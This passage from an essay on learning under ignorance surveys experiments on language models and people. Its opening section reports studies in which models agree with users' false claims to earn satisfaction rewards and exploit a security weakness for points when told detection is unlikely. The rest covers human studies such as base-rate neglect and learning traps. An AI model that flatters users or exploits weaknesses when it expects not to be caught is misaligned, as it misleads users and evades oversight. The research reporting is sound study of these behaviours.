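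### Beliefs imposed by instruction

Xu and colleagues, who apply Berk–Nash theory to language models, went beyond observation by trying to control the models' beliefs. They tested six models in 2026: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In both experiments, a model made 50 choices in a row and was shown the results of its last ten. Its weights never changed, so any learning took place within the prompt.

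In one experiment, a user stated something false, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree or to correct the user. Each choice earned a reward with a fixed probability. The prompt told the model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score", but not what to believe about which choice would do so. The models reliably settled on correcting the user only when correcting earned a reward more than half the time and agreeing less than half the time. When both choices usually earned a reward, a model often stuck with agreeing, and when both usually earned nothing, it kept switching.

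Xu and colleagues take this to confirm that the models have an incorrect representation of what earns approval. But too little exploration would produce much of the same pattern, even in a model with a good set of hypotheses.

The other experiment imposed beliefs through the prompt. The model could report a security weakness for a guaranteed 10 points, or exploit it and gain 100 points if undetected and lose 100 if caught. Exploiting has the higher expected value only if the chance of being caught is below 45 per cent. One prompt told the model that the risk was under 10 per cent and that it rarely updated this belief, even after failures. Another told it that the risk was over 90 per cent. A third told it to use the observed frequency of being caught, but to keep its estimate between 10 and 60 per cent.

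With the optimistic prompt, the models exploited the weakness nearly every time, even when they were certain to be caught and so scored 110 points a round less than they would have by reporting it. With the pessimistic prompt, they almost never exploited it, even when detection was impossible. With the third prompt, they exploited it less as the risk rose, but often didn't stop completely once the risk passed 45 per cent. The short history may partly explain this, because after ten rounds of reporting it no longer included any round in which the model had been caught.

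The prompts in these experiments supplied the models' beliefs. A model that was told not to learn from failure was following instructions when it didn't learn, so the results are little evidence of whether models form such beliefs in training or hold on to them unprompted. The prompts also differed in more than the beliefs. The optimistic prompt described the model as a hacker, and the pessimistic one listed safety as its highest priority, which alone could have stopped it from exploiting anything.

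The experiment varied the model's hypothesis space, which is the set of probabilities it could consider. It didn't compare a single distribution with an unweighted set. Xu and colleagues conclude that designers should make AI systems unable to form the optimistic beliefs that would justify unsafe actions. This would use fragile learning as a safeguard. Like a dogmatic prior, the restriction protects the agent only if its designers have correctly identified what is unsafe.

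## Experiments with people

An experimenter can't set a person's prior, but can choose what to tell people before they start learning. Some participants get facts that suggest a wrong answer, or an incomplete description of the task. Comparing them with participants who were told something different helps to show why people fail to learn.

### Two hundred rounds of feedback

Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, told 64 students that 15 out of 100 projects were successes, and that a test of a randomly drawn project was right 80 per cent of the time. The students had to state the chance that a project was a success after a positive test and after a negative one. For a positive test, Bayes' rule gives

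0.15 × 0.8 / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.41

The correct answer for a negative test is 4 per cent. More than half the students answered 80 per cent for a positive test and 20 per cent for a negative one, which ignores how rare successes are. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect.

The students then repeated the task for a total of 200 rounds, with a new project each time. After every round they saw the test result and whether the project had succeeded, and a list of all past results stayed on the screen. Another 64 students did the same task without knowing the share of successes or the accuracy of the test. They couldn't work out the answer at the start, but they could estimate it from the results. Nobody's answers affected the feedback.

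The informed students' average answer for a positive test fell from 64 to 54 per cent, so they still thought success more likely than failure. The uninformed students' average fell from 60 to 46 per cent. The difference came from the informed students who had first answered 80 and 20 per cent, since the other informed students ended up about as accurate as the uninformed ones.

Thirteen per cent of the informed students gave the answers 80 and 20 in both the first round and the last. By then a typical student had seen 59 positive tests, and about 24 of those projects had succeeded. Those results are about three billion times more likely if the chance of success is 41 per cent than if it is 80 per cent. A precise agent would have changed its mind even if it had initially given the right answer a probability of only one in a million.

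### Attention to the evidence

Esponda and colleagues ran further versions of the experiment to find out why the feedback had so little effect. In one pair of versions, students could lock in their answers at any point, and the computer repeated those answers in all later rounds, but locking in didn't let anyone leave early. Half of the informed students chose to see more than 20 rounds of feedback, compared with 94 per cent of the uninformed. Four per cent of the informed students and 31 per cent of the uninformed watched all 200 rounds.

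Someone who knows the facts and uses them correctly needs less feedback, so stopping early isn't always a mistake. Informed students who had avoided base-rate neglect also stopped early, and they learned about as well as the uninformed students. The students who had neglected the base rate did worse.

In another version, the computer told informed students after the first round if their answers were wrong, without correcting them. Their average answer for a positive test fell to 43 per cent by the end. A third version replaced the list of past results with a table that showed how often projects had succeeded after each test result. The final averages were 44 per cent for informed students and 41 per cent for uninformed ones.

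To separate confidence from inattention, Esponda and colleagues fitted a simple Bayesian model:

final answer = (η × first answer + σn × observed frequency) / (η + σn)

Here n is the number of relevant results, η is the number of results the first answer counts for, and σ is the share of the results the person takes in. For positive tests, they estimated η at 4.2 and σ at 0.10 for informed students, and η at 2.2 and σ at 0.18 for uninformed ones.

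After 59 positive tests, these figures imply answers of about 51 per cent for the informed students and 44 per cent for the uninformed. If the informed students had taken in as much as the uninformed ones, they would have reached about 47.5 per cent, so attention explains roughly half of the gap and confidence the rest. If they had used every result, they would have reached 42.5 per cent. Their greater confidence would then have hardly mattered, because a prior worth four observations is easily outweighed by that many results. These figures are averages, however, and some students never changed their answers at all.

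### Is it better to start ignorant?

In this task, people who started without the facts ended up with more accurate beliefs than those who started with them. The effect was large enough that the informed group misjudged which outcome was more likely. This supports the critics' claim that early confidence can stop people from heeding evidence.

The experiment by Esponda and colleagues is weaker support for representing ignorance separately from probability. They varied what people knew, but they can't tell whether the uninformed students held one distribution or many. They also told those students that they didn't yet have enough information for a good answer. The informed students got no such warning at first. When the computer gave them one in the later version, they learned as well as the uninformed group, so doubt about their first answer was enough to improve their learning even though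 they still had the facts.

Ignorance also had a disadvantage, which appeared when both groups got a new problem at the end. In this problem, 95 per cent of projects were successes and the test was 85 per cent accurate. Everybody knew these figures this time, and nobody got feedback. About 47 per cent of the previously uninformed students neglected the base rate, compared with 25 per cent of the others. Some of the informed students had evidently learned why their first answer was wrong, which the uninformed students had no chance to do. The informed group's average answers were still far from correct, at 85 per cent after a positive test and 41 per cent after a negative one, when the right answers were 99 and 77.

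The main result held up in a different problem, which Esponda and colleagues gave online in four versions, each to 130 people. A participant and a computer each voted for a safe option or a risky one. The safe option paid $6 and won if it got at least one vote. The risky option had a 40 per cent chance of paying $10 and otherwise paid nothing. The computer voted for the risky option only when it would pay $10. A participant who voted for the risky option could therefore never earn less than $6, but many people treated the choice as a question of how much risk they wanted to take.

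Participants then saw, over 99 rounds, what people who had voted each way earned. By the last round, 57 per cent of those who knew the payoffs and the computer's rule voted for the risky option, compared with 75 per cent of those who had started without that information. When Esponda and colleagues gave a deliberately complicated description of the options, informed people were less sure of their first answers and the gap narrowed to 70 against 73 per cent. This is good evidence that misplaced confidence causes the gap, since the complicated description made the task harder but improved informed people's final choices.

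Similar neglect occurs outside the laboratory. Esponda and colleagues cite research by Rema Hanna and others on Indonesian seaweed farmers who kept using pods of the wrong size. Their own harvests contained evidence that size mattered, but the farmers hadn't examined their results in a way that would have shown it.

### Learning traps

The students in the project experiment received evidence whatever they believed, but people who must choose what to try may never receive it. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, start from the "hot stove effect", in which someone wrongly thinks an option is bad, avoids it and so never discovers the mistake. They focus on false rules that make people avoid a whole class of options.

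Suppose packages are blue or red and square or round, and all four kinds are equally common. Opening a blue square package loses a point, opening any other earns a point, and leaving a package closed earns nothing. Someone who has opened a few blue square packages may decide that blue ones are bad. From then on they open only red packages, and every result fits the rule. They earn an average of 0.5 points a package, when they could earn 0.75 by avoiding only the blue square ones.

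Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, found that people fall into this kind of trap, in which attention to one feature hides the importance of another, even after several changes that should have helped them escape. People who saw the results of the options they had declined mostly learned to use both features, so the rule wasn't too hard to learn, and the others failed because they lacked this evidence.

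Someone who reasons with probabilities can still leave the trap. If they expected 100 more packages and gave blue round ones just a 4 per cent chance of containing a reward, opening one would be worth the risk. People who stay in the trap must be nearly certain of the rule, be looking only a short way ahead, or have stopped thinking about shape, and their choices are the same in all three cases.

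*Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* (Liquin and Gopnik, 2022) tested children and adults on a trap of this kind. Trying an object could bring a reward or a penalty, and anyone who avoided everything that looked risky would learn the wrong rule. In three studies, preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and learned the true structure better. Like the adults, the children expected exploration to bring penalties, but they explored anyway.

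Their fourth study separated the effect of the evidence from that of the learner. Children who saw the kind of evidence that adults typically collect learned like adults, and adults who saw the kind that children collect learned like children. So the adults could still learn the right rule from suitable evidence. This fits the defenders' view that poor exploration causes many of the failures that critics blame on how agents represent ignorance.

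Gopnik writes in *Why Children Learn Better Than Adults*, in The Wall Street Journal, that the children learned more "but at a cost". Whether their strategy was better depends on how long the knowledge stays useful. The children may also have explored because they enjoyed making something happen, rather than to learn.

### Do surprises make people learn faster?

A precise agent with a sensible prior over changes learns slowly while the world seems stable and quickly after a surprise that suggests a change. To test whether people do the same, researchers estimate their learning rate, which is how far they move their expectation toward an outcome, as a fraction of the gap between the two. Someone who expected 50 and saw 100 will next expect 70 if their learning rate is 0.4, and 90 if it is 0.8.

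In 2007, Timothy Behrens and colleagues had people choose between two options whose odds were stable in some periods and kept changing in others. People had higher learning rates when the odds kept changing, according to *Inducing Affective Learning Biases with Cognitive Training and Prefrontal tDCS*. *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World* (2023) reports the same result with 20 participants, whose average learning rates were 0.39 with no changes, 0.55 with a few and 0.75 with many. In *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards* (2017), people adjusted their learning rates separately for wins and losses, and learned faster from whichever was more changeable.

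Some experiments, however, have found lower learning rates in more changeable environments, which is why *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* (2025) calls the evidence equivocal. One difficulty is that a surprise can also be noise. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* (2021) points out that a learner has to estimate noise and changeability together. Someone who mistakes noise for change will learn too fast, and a researcher who measures only the learning rate can't tell which of the two the person misjudged.

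Matthew Nassar and colleagues studied individual surprises with a task in which people predict a number. In the version that *Functional brain network reconfiguration during learning in a dynamic environment* (2020) describes, they place a bucket where they expect a bag to fall, on a scale from 0 to 300. The bags land around a fixed point, with some scatter, until that point suddenly jumps. A nearly optimal learner has the learning rate

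α = Ω + (1 − Ω) × τ

where Ω is the probability that a jump has just happened and τ reflects how unsure the learner still is about the current point. If a jump has a prior probability H of happening before each bag, then

Ω = H/300 / (H/300 + (1 − H) × N)

where N is the probability density of the observed position if nothing has changed.

Suppose H is 0.1, τ is 0.1 and the learner expects a standard deviation of 25. A bag that lands 10 units from the bucket gives a learning rate of 0.12, so the learner barely moves. A bag 75 units away gives 0.71, and one 100 units away gives 0.99, so the learner starts again almost entirely from the latest bag. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* reports that this model captures key aspects of how people perform.

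People may produce this behaviour without calculating any of these probabilities. In *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems*, Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2013) approximated the Bayesian solution with a few simple rules that run side by side. Each rule moves its own estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new outcome, and the learner changes how much it relies on each rule. They found that the mixture matched people's predictions. Wilson and colleagues published a correction in 2018, reporting an error that changed some of the results.

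*Widely used bandit tasks elicit diverging belief updating phenotypes in healthy adults* (2026) criticises many popular models for building in the assumption that learning speeds up with surprise or uncertainty. A good fit then shows only that such a model does better than the models it was compared with.

### When nobody mentions the jumps

*Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty* (Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts, 2011) examined what people do when their description of the task leaves out the possibility of change. Participants made about 500 choices among six locations. The three blue locations paid 1, 0 or −1 Swiss francs, and the three red locations paid 2, 0 or −2. From time to time, the odds changed abruptly at all three locations of one colour at once, four times as often for red as for blue.

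Thirty participants were told in the instructions that jumps would occur, but not when or how often. A Bayesian model that allowed for jumps explained their choices better than simple reinforcement learning, which adjusts the value of an option after each result. Another 43 participants got only the rules of the game, and the Bayesian model no longer explained choices better. A third group of 32 got a description of everything except the jumps, with a warning that it was incomplete and an invitation to look for more. Reinforcement learning explained this group's choices slightly better than the Bayesian model did.

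Many of the 75 people in the two uninformed groups didn't notice the jumps. One explained a run of losses at a favourite location by saying "I tried to be rational and stay since it was the good one". These people recovered poorly from error, like the learner that has seen 200 tosses and assumes nobody will swap the coin. The cause was that they hadn't considered that jumps could happen. Participants who knew that jumps were possible often judged quite accurately how the two colours differed.

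In this comparison, practice may have helped some of the better-informed players, because Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts invited people from the least informed group to take part in the other two. But a group of 62 in the original experiment also knew about the jumps, and the Bayesian model fitted their choices well too.

The result is evidence against the idea that admitting ignorance is enough to lead people to the missing possibility. The third group knew that its description was incomplete, and a catch-all would have added little more information. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts also argue against turning this kind of ignorance into extra probabilities, because there are too many possible models for Bayesian updating to handle. They suggest that people sensibly fall back on reinforcement learning, which uses neither a single distribution nor a credal set.

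They also asked whether people seek out options they know little about, as someone who valued information would. The Bayesian model fit worse with a bonus for poorly known options and better with a penalty for them. *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More*, a later analysis of the same task, found that people avoided options whose odds they knew poorly but were also drawn to options whose odds had probably just changed. The avoidance could make someone settle on an option too early, while the attraction to change would help them recover.

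### Experience with unknown odds

If people's dislike of unknown odds comes from ignorance, it ought to fade as they learn. Aurélien Baillon and colleagues tested this in 2018 with bets on the prices of newly listed shares, for which people had no price history at first and then some. In the model they used, a person who gives an event a probability P acts as if its weight were

(1 − a) × P + (a − b)/2

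The number b measures pessimism, and a measures insensitivity, a tendency to treat events as closer in probability than the person believes they are. If a is 0.4 and b is 0, events with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 get weights of 0.26 and 0.74.

The formula can be read in terms of credal sets, with the agent's probability for the event ranging from (1 − a) × P to (1 − a) × P + a. The agent uses the bottom of that range if b equals a, as maximin requires, and the middle if b is 0.

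Baillon and colleagues found that insensitivity fell as people saw more of the price history, while pessimism didn't change. People moved towards maximising expected value but didn't fully reach it. So the range narrowed as evidence accumulated, as it does in Walley's model of the bag of marbles.

This contradicts what some theories of imprecise learning predict. According to *Do Bayesians learn their way out of ambiguity?*, agents with beliefs of this form become more ambiguity-sensitive as data accumulate, under three standard rules for updating. If the agent updates every member of its credal set by Bayes' rule, the new value of a is

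a / (a + (1 − a) × P(data))

Any long record of data has a tiny probability, so the denominator approaches a and the fraction approaches 1. Ten tosses of a fair coin raise the fraction from 0.1 to 0.99. People evidently don't learn this way.

*Learning about the Ellsberg Paradox reduces, but does not abolish, ambiguity aversion* reports that explanation, like experience, has an effect. Some of the preference for known odds in Ellsberg's problem therefore looks like a mistake that people are willing to correct, but some of it remains after they learn about the paradox.

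### Unforeseen events in the laboratory

In *Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2024) tested reverse Bayesianism, the rule that a discovery should leave the ratios between old probabilities unchanged. Participants didn't systematically depart from the rule when the new situation kept elements of the old one. But when the whole regime might have changed, they eventually replaced their old model with a completely different one.

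Both findings seem reasonable. A regime change removes the reason for trusting the old ratios, much as contaminated test strips remove the food inspector's reason for believing the kitchen is dirty. But the absence of a systematic departure applies only to the group as a whole, and individuals could have erred in opposite directions.

Becker and colleagues add in the 2020 version of the paper that participants didn't seem to expect an unknown event when they had no reasonable way to foresee one. They coped well once it happened, partly because an unforeseen outcome is obvious when it occurs. In the game with six locations, by contrast, a jump looked just like bad luck, and nobody could tell when the old description had failed.

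### What behaviour can reveal

In the first round of the project experiment, 45 per cent of the uninformed students answered 50 per cent to both questions. That answer could express a uniform distribution, a vacuous belief or a polite refusal to guess. Watching them learn doesn't settle which. An agent that uses Walley's model with two imaginary draws and reports the middle of its interval gives, after n successes in N trials,

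(n + 1)/(N + 2)

This is exactly what a precise agent with a uniform prior reports, so the two give identical answers for ever.

Bets can reveal more, since someone who makes the usual choices in Ellsberg's problem can't be maximising expected value with a single distribution. But those choices don't show whether the cause is belief or attitude, because someone who has a single distribution but weighs it in a distorted way could make the same bets.

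People's actions can also differ from their beliefs. *Compulsivity Reveals a Novel Dissociation between Action and Confidence* (2017) compared people with a nearly optimal Bayesian learner in a prediction task. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder changed their predictions too readily after small errors. Their stated confidence still tracked the evidence well, so their predictions alone were a misleading measure of what they had learned.

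Even a complete account of human belief wouldn't determine how an agent should represent ignorance. More than half the informed students neglected base rates, for example, which nobody recommends. People also have limited attention and memory, so a habit that serves them well may be useless to an agent that can take in all 200 results without effort. The experiments are relevant to the dispute mainly because they test remedies, and none of the remedies that worked required people to stop using probabilities.
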